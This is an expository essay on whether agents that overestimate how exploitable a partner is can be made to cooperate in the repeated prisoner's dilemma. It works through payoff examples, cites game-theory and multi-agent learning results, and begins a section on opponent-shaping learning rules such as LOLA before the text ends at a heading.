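# Can agents that overestimate how exploitable a partner is be made to cooperate reliably?

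## How misjudging a partner leads to mutual defection

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), gives the example of two industrial nations with trade barriers. Each does better to keep its own barriers whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither had any. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player version. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players face it many times, and each can base its choices on what has happened so far.

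Repetition makes cooperation possible because a player who defects today may face retaliation tomorrow. But with repetition, an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program that chooses moves) can also wrongly believe that its partner will put up with exploitation. The agent then gains for a round or two, the partner retaliates, and the two may go on defecting against each other permanently. A partner's exploitability is how much an agent can gain over the whole interaction by taking advantage of that partner instead of cooperating. An agent that overestimates its partner's exploitability expects to exploit the partner for more, or for longer, than it can.

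### The game and the basic strategies

In each round both players choose at the same time. The payoffs are the ones that Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, describe as the conventional values:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, so a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. Receiving the same payoff in every round forever is therefore worth ten times that payoff, which makes permanent mutual cooperation worth 30 and permanent mutual defection worth 10.

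A pushover keeps cooperating no matter how often its partner exploits it. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. A naive learner instead adjusts its strategy to raise its own reward and ignores that its partner is also learning.

The best response to a strategy is whatever earns the agent the most against it. Against a pushover that means defecting in every round, for a total of 50. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger it means cooperating in every round, for 30. Permanent defection against either of them brings 5 once and 1 from then on, which comes to 14. (Alternating between defection and cooperation does better against tit-for-tat, at 26.3, but still falls short of 30.)

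So the right choice depends on which partner the agent has. A history of mutual cooperation doesn't help it find out, because the pushover, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all make the same moves as long as the agent cooperates.

### What a wrong belief costs

Suppose the agent thinks its partner is a pushover with probability q and grim trigger otherwise. Permanent cooperation is worth 30 against either type. Permanent defection is worth 50 against a pushover and 14 against grim trigger, so its expected value is 50q + 14(1 − q). The agent therefore expects more from defecting when q is above 16/36, or about 0.44. Delaying defection doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing about its partner while it waits.

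An agent that puts q at 0.6 expects 35.6 from defection and 30 from cooperation, so it defects. If only one partner in ten is actually a pushover, its average result is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 14 = 17.6. This is about half of what it expected and 12.4 less than it would have got by cooperating. The whole loss comes from overestimating q, since the agent calculated its expected payoffs correctly from that estimate.

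A more patient agent can put a higher probability on its partner being a pushover and still cooperate, but only up to a limit. For a discount factor δ of at least one half, it defects once that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(2δ), which is always below one half. Even an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present will therefore defect if it thinks its partner is more likely than not a pushover.

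The agent's confidence in its estimate also matters. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the prisoner's dilemma, argues that cooperation depends on what players believe about each other's altruism and on how robust that belief is to error. A crude version of this idea applies to the example here. If the agent's best guess is 0.6 but it thinks the true figure could be 0.4, defection might be worth only 28.4, and a sufficiently cautious agent would cooperate.

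A program called Downing made roughly this mistake in a computer tournament that Axelrod ran around 1980. In the tournament, 14 entries, plus one that moved at random, played 200 rounds against each other with the payoffs above and no discounting. Steady mutual cooperation earned each player 600 points. Downing estimated how its partner responded to its moves, but its starting estimate was that the partner did not respond at all, so it opened with two defections. In the score table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, Downing earned 597 against tit-for-tat and 202 against the entry that played grim trigger, which itself earned 207. The last two totals imply that Downing earned 5 points in the first round, cooperated in only two of the remaining 199, and spent the other 197 in mutual defection.

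### Probing a partner

Downing's two results differ by almost 400 points because tit-for-tat forgives and grim trigger does not. An agent that suspects its partner is exploitable can make use of forgiveness by probing, which means defecting once to find out whether the partner retaliates. After the probe, it can cooperate once and then defect for good only if the partner did not retaliate.

Against tit-for-tat, the agent earns 5 in the first round. In the second round, tit-for-tat copies the defection while the agent cooperates, so the agent gets 0. Tit-for-tat then copies that cooperation, and both earn 3 in every round from the third on. The agent's total is 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, which is 0.7 less than it would get from plain cooperation. Against a pushover, the agent earns 5, then 3, then 5 in every later round. Its total is 5 + 2.7 + 40.5 = 48.2, which is 18.2 more than it would get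 from plain cooperation.

If these are the only two types possible, probing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a pushover is above 0.7/18.9, so a chance of 4% is enough. The agent therefore loses little by testing a forgiving partner. An agent that would otherwise act on its belief and defect permanently does better to probe first, unless it is about 89% sure of a pushover. However, this also gives a self-interested agent reason to defect once against nearly every partner, which is worse for the partners.

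A partner playing grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. If the agent probes such a partner, cooperates in rounds two and three, and then gives up on cooperation because the partner is still defecting, it ends with 12.3, which is less than it would have earned by defecting throughout. If one partner in ten is a pushover, a 7% chance of meeting grim trigger is enough for probing to lower the agent's expected payoff.

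A probe can also lead the agent to misjudge its partner. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it lets a single defection pass. The agent then takes it for a pushover and defects for good, exploiting it for two more rounds before it retaliates. The agent earns 22.0 in total. Tit-for-two-tats is exploitable to some degree, since an agent that alternates between defection and cooperation never triggers retaliation and earns 40.5. But the probing agent wrongly expects the 50 it would earn against a pushover.

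| Partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects | Agent probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushover | 30 | 50 | 48.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 29.3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 17.6 | 22.0 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 12.3 |

In line with these figures, Axelrod found in his tournaments that it was better to respond quickly to a defection, though he had expected it would be best to be slow to anger. The longer a defection goes unanswered, the more likely the other player is to conclude that defection is worthwhile. On this view, a partner that responds slowly is partly to blame when the other player overestimates how exploitable it is.

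### How one defection spreads

The probe loses few points against tit-for-tat only because the prober does not retaliate when punished. If the prober also plays tit-for-tat, it copies the punishing defection, and the retaliation continues. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects once. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap moves every round after that, so each alternately earns 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 a round instead of the 3 they earned by cooperating.

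The alternation is fragile. In every round of it one player is due to cooperate. If that player defects instead, both have defected in the same round, both copy what they saw, and they defect from then on at 1 point a round. An accident will do as well as a deliberate exploit, and so will a misreading, since a player that wrongly thinks it saw a defection retaliates just the same. (A stray act of cooperation by the player due to defect would mend matters, but nothing in tit-for-tat produces one.)

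Once both players defect, each has a short-term reason to keep defecting. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) records language models' explanations for their moves under these payoffs. After eight straight rounds of mutual defection, a Gemini model wrote that cooperating risked a payoff of 0, while defecting would bring 1, or 5 if the partner cooperated. It also cited the game's uncertain length as a reason to defect. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its move, but the argument is a natural one, and it compares the payoffs of a single round.

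Over more rounds, offering to cooperate can score better than continuing to defect. Suppose the agent cooperates for two rounds and goes back to defecting if the partner does not respond. Against tit-for-tat, the agent loses a point at first, but cooperation then resumes and the agent totals 27, compared with 10 from mutual defection. Against grim trigger, it totals 8.1. The offer is therefore worth making if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above about 10%. An agent that has drawn too strong a conclusion from eight rounds of defection will put the chance lower than that, even though a tit-for-tat partner in the same deadlock would also have defected in all eight rounds.

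### Three causes of exploitation that look alike

An observer cannot tell from an agent's moves alone why it exploits its partner. One possible cause is a false belief about the partner, as in the worked example, where the agent plans well but misjudges its partner.

A short planning horizon has the same effect even without a false belief. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 that knows for certain its partner plays grim trigger values cooperation at 5 and defection at 5.7, so it defects. An agent that considers only the current round defects against everyone. Its beliefs about its partner make no difference, because the pushover and grim trigger would both cooperate in that round. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes this effect in a planning algorithm. With a short horizon, the algorithm may choose the same opening moves under quite different beliefs, because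 the differences between possible partners appear only beyond that horizon.

The third possibility is learning that involves no belief about the partner. Suppose a naive learner plays a partner that cooperates with probability p, whatever the learner does. Defecting earns an average of 1 + 4p a round and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting always earns 1 + p more. The learner shifts towards defection because it has brought more reward, and the advantage is largest against the most cooperative partner. If the partner learns in the same way, both drift to mutual defection and earn 1 point a round, without either ever having judged the other to be exploitable.

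One way to separate the causes of defection is to tell the agent, credibly, that its partner plays grim trigger, meaning it cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. An agent that wrongly believed its partner was exploitable should start to cooperate, while an agent with too short a horizon will keep defecting. A naive learner can't use this information and will change only when its rewards do. Simulated learners and language models do exploit partners that always cooperate, but this is much less informative because exploiting such partners is the best response.

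In practice, belief and horizon interact. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, gave a planning algorithm ten candidate descriptions of its partner, one of which was always true, and ran it on 78 different two-player games. They varied the prior belief, which is the probability the algorithm assigned to each candidate before play began. The algorithm often identified the true partner within 3 to 5 rounds, but the prior could still have a significant effect on its long-run earnings. They attribute this to the prior's influence on the opening moves, which shape how the partner behaves afterwards, so play has already taken a different course by the time the algorithm identifies its partner. The extreme case is a grim trigger partner, which defects forever after a single defection, so one mistaken defection permanently ends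 cooperation.

A deep enough planning horizon reduced the harm because the algorithm could then detect that its opening had been a mistake and correct for it. But the computation grows exponentially with planning depth, and lengthening the horizon too little sometimes increased the effect of the prior. As explained above, this is likely because an agent that plans a little further ahead starts to distinguish between possible partners, and so acts on a belief that may be false.

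These results are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in the prisoner's dilemma. Only one of the 78 games is a prisoner's dilemma, and Albrecht and colleagues left it out of the runs against learning partners because they excluded every game in which the partner had one action that was best whatever the other player did. Their algorithm also had an easier task than an agent meeting strangers may face, because its list of possible partner behaviors always included the true one.

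### Four tests of robust cooperation

A remedy for overestimated exploitability must produce robust cooperation, because an agent that simply always cooperates is easy to exploit. Cooperation is robust if the agent keeps it up with willing partners, resists exploiters, recovers after errors, and also cooperates with willing partners it did not meet in training.

Sustaining cooperation with a willing partner is easy for a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, but harder for an agent that keeps learning. *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching curriculum from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes static agents, which stop developing after training, from agents that continue to learn in use. An agent that continues to learn may cooperate today and discover next month that a tolerant partner doesn't punish defections.

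A cooperative agent, unlike a merely generous one, resists exploiters. *Cooperative AI Foundation's Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, gives a practical reason for this distinction: hardly anyone would deploy an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas. Against a permanent defector, such an agent earns nothing, while tit-for-tat earns 9 points, one less than the maximum possible.

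A useful test of whether cooperation recovers after an error has to follow both players for several rounds. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts a defection as forgiven if the other player cooperates in the next round, and as met with retaliation if that player defects. By this measure, neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger ever forgives, even though tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does and grim trigger never cooperates again.

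*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives a small demonstration of how language-model agents respond to a forced defection, in a game where each agent chooses a quantity and a larger quantity cuts into the other's profit. In round 6 the experimenters forced one agent's quantity up to 5.625, and the other retaliated by choosing 5.0. In round 7 they forced it down to 2.5, as a kind of apology, and the other returned to 3.75. Cooperation did not last to the end of the game. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent played its exact short-term best response. Because the experimenters forced the apology, the demonstration doesn't show whether the agents would have returned to cooperation on their own.

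Recovering from accidental defections trades off against resisting exploiters. Two tit-for-two-tats players keep cooperating after a stray defection that would make two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. But an exploiter can defect against tit-for-two-tats every other round, leaving it with 14.2 instead of the 30 it would have got from cooperation. Grim trigger gives an exploiter only one good round, but a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good.

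The test with unfamiliar partners is needed because success with familiar ones may not carry over. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament, but when Rapoport and colleagues used the same match scores and split the 15 programs into groups of five, with a final for the group winners, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the 756,756 possible draws. The entry that had finished second in the original tournament won 30%. They attributed much of tit-for-tat's original success to the presence of two programs, one of them Downing. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* also criticizes the narrow range of entries, and describes a later study that used 195 strategies from published work.

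## What game theory says about wrong beliefs and limited reasoning

Overestimating how exploitable a partner is leads an agent to defect. Other beliefs about a partner lead it to cooperate, even when they are probably false. One such belief can keep two self-interested players cooperating through most of a game in which they would otherwise never cooperate.

### A small chance of meeting tit-for-tat

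Suppose two players know that their game will last exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a self-interested player defects in it. Both players foresee this, so cooperating in round 99 earns them nothing in round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same argument applies to round 98 and every round before it. This reasoning, called backward induction, leaves constant defection as the only outcome of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies such that no player could earn more by changing its own strategy alone.

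People in experiments nonetheless cooperate in games of known length. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that this can happen when one player thinks there is a small chance that the other simply plays tit-for-tat without calculating.

An example without discounting shows how the doubt works. If self-interested partners defected from the start, a partner that cooperated in round 1 would have to be playing tit-for-tat, and the agent's best response would be to cooperate until the last round. But a self-interested partner could then gain by imitating tit-for-tat. In a ten-round game, it cooperates in round 1 while the agent defects, and earns 0. In round 2 it copies the agent's defection while the agent cooperates to make peace, and it earns 5. Both cooperate from round 3 to round 8. The partner defects in round 9,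 one round before the agent planned to, and both defect in round 10. The partner earns 29 in total, compared with 10 for defecting throughout, so defection from the start cannot be an equilibrium.

In the equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues describe, the agent knows only that its partner may be playing tit-for-tat, but it cooperates because it risks so little. Suppose it cooperates until its partner defects or the last round arrives, then defects. Compared with constant defection, this strategy loses 1 point against a partner that defects at once and gains 2N − 2 points against tit-for-tat in a game of N rounds. It is therefore better than constant defection when the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1/(2N − 1), which is 1 in 199 for 100 rounds. With only two rounds left, the threshold rises to 1 in 3, so cooperation breaks down near the end, when there is too little left to gain. The maximum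 number of rounds with a defection depends on the chance of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game, so longer games have a larger share of cooperative rounds.

Believing that the partner is a pushover does none of this. It gives the agent a reason to defect, and a self-interested partner has no reason to imitate a pushover, since that reputation would give it only zero payoffs. Both beliefs are about a partner that cooperates in the first round, but they differ in how the agent expects the partner to respond to defection. That expectation determines whether the belief supports or undermines cooperation.

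The argument depends on the demanding condition that the partner knows the agent suspects it of playing tit-for-tat. Otherwise the partner has no reputation to protect. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory by controlling whether people could build reputations and by changing how likely they thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. They report that the responses strongly supported the theory's prediction.

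Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough (common knowledge means that both players know the number, know that the other knows it, and so on). Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated a population without such doubt, in which successful strategies spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before exploiters eventually wiped it out. Nachbar also attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to the simulation's restricted set of strategies, which left no equilibrium of pure defection.

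### Not knowing what the partner believes

*Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) studies what happens when a player doesn't know how much its partner trusts it. The players meet only once. An honest player always cooperates, while a strategic player chooses whether to. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player that defects against a cooperating strategic partner gets b, which is more than 1. If the partner is honest, the defector also suffers a moral penalty m, large enough that it would have preferred to cooperate. A player that cooperates with a defector loses an amount that only that player knows.

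They compare two situations. In one, both players put the same probability on the other being honest, and both know this. In the other, neither knows the other's probability. The effect of this uncertainty depends on the level of trust, as an example with b and m both equal to 3 shows. Let the private losses, and in the uncertain case also the partner's belief, be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Solving their equations gives these shares of strategic players who cooperate:

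| Player's belief that the partner is honest | Beliefs known to both | Partner's belief unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 0% |
| 60% | 63% | 100% |

The more likely a strategic partner is to cooperate, the more a player gains by defecting here. A player with a 30% belief who knows that its partner is equally distrustful expects a strategic partner to cooperate only 15% of the time. If it doesn't know the partner's belief, it has to allow for more trusting partners and expects 46%, so it has more to gain from defecting. With a 60% belief, it has more to gain from defecting when it knows the partner shares its belief, because it then expects 63% cooperation rather than 46%.

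A partner's willingness to cooperate becomes a reason to cooperate in return once a player's belief exceeds (b − 1)/m, which is two-thirds in this example. Lukyanov and Li show that when two players know each other's beliefs and only one is above this threshold, the distrustful player cooperates less often if the other becomes more trusting, because it treats the other's willingness to cooperate as an opportunity to defect.

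So an agent may exploit a trusting partner it has judged correctly. The model is less helpful as a remedy, because trust leads to cooperation in it only through the moral cost, m. If m is zero, an honest partner is easy to exploit, and a strategic player defects whatever it believes. Lukyanov and Li sketch a version with many periods in which a damaged reputation replaces the moral cost. In the main model, nobody can retaliate or learn. A designer who wanted an artificial agent to behave as the model predicts would have to build in the moral cost, for instance as a penalty for defecting against cooperators.

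### What experience corrects

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that misjudges its partner learns to predict the partner's play. The game goes on forever, and each player knows its own payoffs. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies its partner might be using, revises them after every round by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence), and plays a best response to its current beliefs. The crucial condition, called a grain of truth, is that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy its partner really uses. Both players then come to predict the future course of play accurately, and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

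The guarantee covers only the moves that occur. Suppose an agent puts a 40% probability on a pushover and 60% on grim trigger, just under the level at which it would defect with the payoffs and discounting used earlier. It cooperates, its partner cooperates, and every prediction it makes about the next round is correct. After a thousand rounds it still puts 40% on a pushover, because both types of partner cooperate as long as the agent does. If the partner is playing grim trigger, the agent never stops overestimating how exploitable the partner is, but this doesn't lower either one's payoff.

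An agent that starts with a 60% probability that its partner is a pushover defects immediately. When a partner playing grim trigger retaliates, that probability falls to zero, but the agent has learned this too late to restore cooperation. Acting on an overestimate of exploitability corrects it, but only by provoking the retaliation that the agent failed to expect.

Pessimism in a deadlock is harder to shift. Suppose an agent and its partner are defecting against each other, and the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat and a 95% chance that it always defects. Offering two cooperative rounds is worthwhile only if the chance of tit-for-tat is at least about 10%, so the agent makes no offer. Both kinds of partner would keep defecting in response to its defections, so the 5% never changes. If the partner does play tit-for-tat, the agent misses the 17 points an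 offer would have gained, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth and it predicts the partner's moves perfectly. Two permanent defectors in a Nash equilibrium would also play this way, so the outcome is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

If an agent is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, an offer is worth making as long as it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that its partner plays tit-for-tat. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent still makes no offers, and nothing it sees will change its belief.

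The grain of truth is also hard to guarantee when the partner is learning too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose the first player's list of possible strategies lacks the one its partner uses, and someone adds it. The first player's beliefs change, so its best strategy changes too, and the new strategy may be missing from the partner's list. Adding it there changes the partner's strategy in turn, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best responses of players who use that same list. Learning can fail badly without such a list. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) proves that in some very simple games of incomplete information, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

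An agent that considers an incomplete list of partner strategies can overestimate exploitability much more, as did the probing agent that mistook tit-for-two-tats for a pushover. If an agent considers only pushovers and grim trigger, it will not expect a partner that tolerates ten defections and then retaliates. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players that do not depend on a fixed list. They hold a hypothesis about the partner, test it against the partner's recent moves, and adopt another when it fails. Such an agent could stop believing that its partner is a pushover after the retaliation, but it cannot use the test to foresee the retaliation.

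The guarantee is weaker still when players see only part of what happens, because Kalai and Lehrer's link to Nash equilibrium requires every player to see every move. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if such players must also learn their rewards from experience, an agent can hold a "dogmatic belief", for example that any departure from its present habits will be catastrophic. The agent then never departs from those habits, so it never finds out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies, however poor, can be the players' best responses to beliefs that nothing they observe contradicts.

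Exploration can break this kind of deadlock, and they suggest Thompson sampling as one way to explore. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, with probability equal to its current belief in each, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the deadlock above, it would act on the tit-for-tat hypothesis 5% of the time, so it would eventually offer to cooperate. But the agent that was cooperating despite a 40% belief that its partner was a pushover would also act on that belief 40% of the time. Against grim trigger, the first resulting defection would end cooperation permanently. Exploration can therefore start cooperation in one pair and end it in another, unless the agent explores only by cooperating when it would otherwise defect.

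### Playing against a copy

So far each agent has treated its own move as a free choice that gives no evidence about the partner's move in the same round. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so can treat their own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice. Their main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an AI agent knowingly plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Both will make the same move, so each gets 3 points if they cooperate or 1 point if they defect. An agent that treats its move as evidence about the copy's move will cooperate, while one that considers only what its move causes will defect, because its move cannot change the copy's.

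This reasoning motivates the definition of a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy must be a best response to its own predictions, including what it infers about others from its own moves. Those predictions must also match the play that actually occurs.

Mutual cooperation meets both conditions. Suppose each twin believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε, and let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, a twin that imagines itself defecting concludes that its partner is defecting too. It therefore expects 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so both twins cooperate, as they predicted.

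In the limit, however, neither agent ever defects, so there is no evidence about what the partner would do in a round where the agent defected. The ordinary formula for the probability would divide zero by zero, so the agent has to rely on its prior beliefs. Suppose it gives the small probability ε to a different event, in which it defects while its partner cooperates. The observed play is the same, but the agent now values defection at 5, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. In general, if the agent thinks its partner would cooperate with probability x when the agent itself defects, it values defection at 1 + 4x and prefers it when x is above one half. Such an agent overestimates how exploitable its partner is within a single round, and a history of mutual cooperation cannot correct the error. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all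 players judge untried moves by one shared account of how their strategies might be related. Some subjective embedded equilibria do not meet this stricter definition.

They show how agents could come to cooperate without knowing in advance that they are copies. Two identical agents play repeated rounds, each caring only about its payoff in the current round, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each assigns some prior probability to its partner being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the partner's strategy was drawn independently from a large set. Both defect at first. Each time their moves match, they raise their estimate that the other is a copy, and they switch to cooperation once that estimate passes 50%. If the prior probability is 10%, they switch once fewer than one in nine of the strategies in the set would have kept defecting this long against a defector. If more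 than one in nine would defect forever, the agents never switch.

This offers a way out of mutual defection without retaliation or forgiveness. It needn't be very risky against a stranger either. If the partner is a permanent defector rather than a copy, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating once, then sees that the partner moved differently and drops the idea that they are the same. The greater weakness is that the agents need a suitable prior. The usual argument for giving copies a high prior is that a world with two identical agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones, but this gives little guidance about a partner that is merely similar.

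The same cooperation can also come from a false belief. In a variation, the agents do not reason about copies at all but suspect that their surroundings simply echo each move back, so that cooperating causes the partner to cooperate. With a strong enough suspicion they settle on cooperation, and since the echo always seems to occur, they never discover the mistake. A partner that did not reason this way could still exploit either kind of agent in a round in which it cooperates. For the same reason, mutual cooperation in a single round is never a Nash equilibrium. (Some of the simulations described later use a training method built on embedded equilibria.)

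### Players with little memory

Backward induction requires players to know when they have reached the last round. In *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman (1985) showed how play changes when they can't count the rounds. His players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. A strategy that always cooperates needs one state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

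Suppose two grim triggers play 100 rounds. Either could gain only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. A machine that returns to an earlier state while its partner keeps cooperating will repeat the same moves forever, so it needs a new state for every round it counts, or 100 in all. If a machine with 99 states defects at all, it must do so by round 99. Defecting first in round 99 earns it 5 and then 1 in the last two rounds, the same 6 points it would have earned by cooperating, and defecting earlier earns it less. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as both machines have at least two states and fewer states than there are rounds.

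Players who prefer simpler strategies may also drop the memory that sustains cooperation. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) considers an infinitely repeated game in which players first maximize their average payoff and then break ties by choosing the machine with the fewest states. Their choice must remain optimal at every stage of the game. Two grim-trigger machines cooperate forever and never enter their defecting states. Each player can therefore remove that state without lowering their payoff, which leaves a one-state machine that always cooperates. The other player's best response is then to defect in every round.

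Under Rubinstein's conditions, a machine keeps only the states it uses. If its threat of punishment always deters defection, it never uses its punishment states and so drops them. A belief that the machine is exploitable would then be correct. Uninterrupted cooperation therefore can't survive, because the machine can keep its threat only if play keeps returning to the punishment states.

The result depends on players being certain that they will never need the threat. If a small share of partners defect permanently, a machine without a punishing state earns 0 against each of them under the earlier discounted payoffs, while grim trigger earns 9. If the extra state lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 points over the whole game, it is worth keeping when just over 1% of partners are permanent defectors, so a few exploiters are enough to keep the other players willing to retaliate.

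### Players with little time

Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that cooperation between automata usually comes from "exhausting" the machine. The players follow a pattern so complicated that keeping up with it uses all their states and leaves none for counting rounds, and such a pattern falls apart with any noise. (Neyman's case of machines too small to count the rounds does not need such a pattern, though an accidental defection still sets off grim trigger.)

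They propose a limit on time instead. Their game runs for a fixed number of clock ticks, and a player that makes no move during a tick waits by default. If only one player waits, both get 0, and if both wait, they get 0 or less. Each comparison takes a player one tick. Grim trigger only has to check whether the partner's last move was cooperation, so it can move in every tick. A player that wants to defect just before the end must also compare a counter with the length of the game. This takes an extra tick, and a partner playing grim trigger treats the missed move as a defection.

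With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, two grim-trigger players earn 300 each over 100 ticks. A player that stops to check the clock earns at most 295, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though both players know when the game will end. Mor and Rosenschein write that a partner that spends too long computing is probably planning to defect. Their result requires that players cannot prepare a separate plan for every possible game length beforehand, because a player with all those plans could pick the right one without counting.

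They also let players leave. A strategy they call Opt-for-Tat cooperates as long as the partner does and otherwise leaves to find someone else. If half of all partners are cooperative and finding a new partner takes one round, then by their formula it earns at least 288 of the 300 points on average. An agent that has provoked grim trigger can also leave and cooperate with someone new.

The danger is that an exploiter can also change partners. If finding a new partner takes a round, a player that defects and leaves collects 5 points over two rounds, while a cooperator collects 6. If finding one took no time, exploiting one stranger after another would earn more than cooperating. Mor and Rosenschein's proof that a player always gains by leaving an unresponsive partner relies on instant rematching, which they concede is unrealistic.

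### Which of these conditions trained networks meet

A trained neural network with fixed parameters and limited memory is a finite automaton, but usually a very large one. A memory of only 20 on-off units has over a million possible states, far more than it needs to count 100 rounds. If the input includes the round number or a transcript of the game, the network doesn't have to count. Neyman's condition will therefore rarely hold unless a designer enforces it. Hiding the length of the game, or ending it at random, is a simpler way to prevent backward induction.

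Time limits apply only in special cases. Many networks do the same amount of computation for every move, so planning a last-round defection causes no delay. A language model that reasons at length before answering takes longer to plan one, but this protects cooperation only if the game keeps running while the model reasons and the partner punishes the delay.

Rubinstein's result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary training, which does not penalize a network for each state it uses. But something similar could happen for another reason. If a network trains only with partners that cooperate, and never defects itself, it never experiences a defection, so it is never rewarded or penalized for how it responds to one. Parameter changes that improve other behavior may then weaken its retaliation unnoticed. Keeping some exploiters among the training partners should guard against this, just as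 a few permanent defectors make the punishing state worth keeping despite the penalty.

The results on learning apply more loosely to networks trained by reward. Such training is not Bayesian updating, and a network has no explicit list of partner strategies to check for a grain of truth. The nearest equivalent is probably the range of partners it trained with. A network that never trained with a partner that tolerates ten defections before retaliating is in much the same position as the agent that considered only pushovers and grim trigger.

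Meulemans and colleagues see a closer match with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI agents, because these models predict actions and observations together and many agents are copies of the same model. But their theorems concern idealized Bayesian agents, whose beliefs must contain a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability. Only tests can show whether a language model treats its own choice as evidence about a copy's choice, and what it expects to happen if it defects.

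## Mathematical analysis of agents that try to steer a partner's learning

A network that learns from reward need not hold any belief about its partner, but its designer can build an assumption about the partner into the learning rule, for example that the partner is a naive learner. An agent with this assumption can try opponent shaping, which means choosing its own behavior to steer what the partner comes to do. If the partner is harder to steer than assumed, the agent overestimates how exploitable the partner is. Experience may never correct this error because it is part of the learning rule.

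### Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, began this line of work with a rule known as LOLA. Each of two agents has a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that determine its strategy. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two sets, and V₁ and V₂ for the total discounted reward that each agent can expect. At each step of training, a naive learner changes θ₁ by

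δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. The calculation treats the partner's parameters as fixed.

A LOLA agent tries to raise the reward it will get after its partner has taken one naive step of size η. It changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The new part is the shaping term, which is the product of two quantities. ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each possible change in its partner's parameters. ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's parameters affect the direction of the partner's next step. The shaping term therefore pushes agent 1 toward strategies that make it in the partner's interest to learn behavior that benefits agent 1.

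Foerster and colleagues left out one further term, the anticipation term. It captures how the partner's upcoming move changes agent 1's best direction, even if agent 1 has no influence over that move. Most later papers keep this term, which affects the numbers in the example below.

### Why LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat

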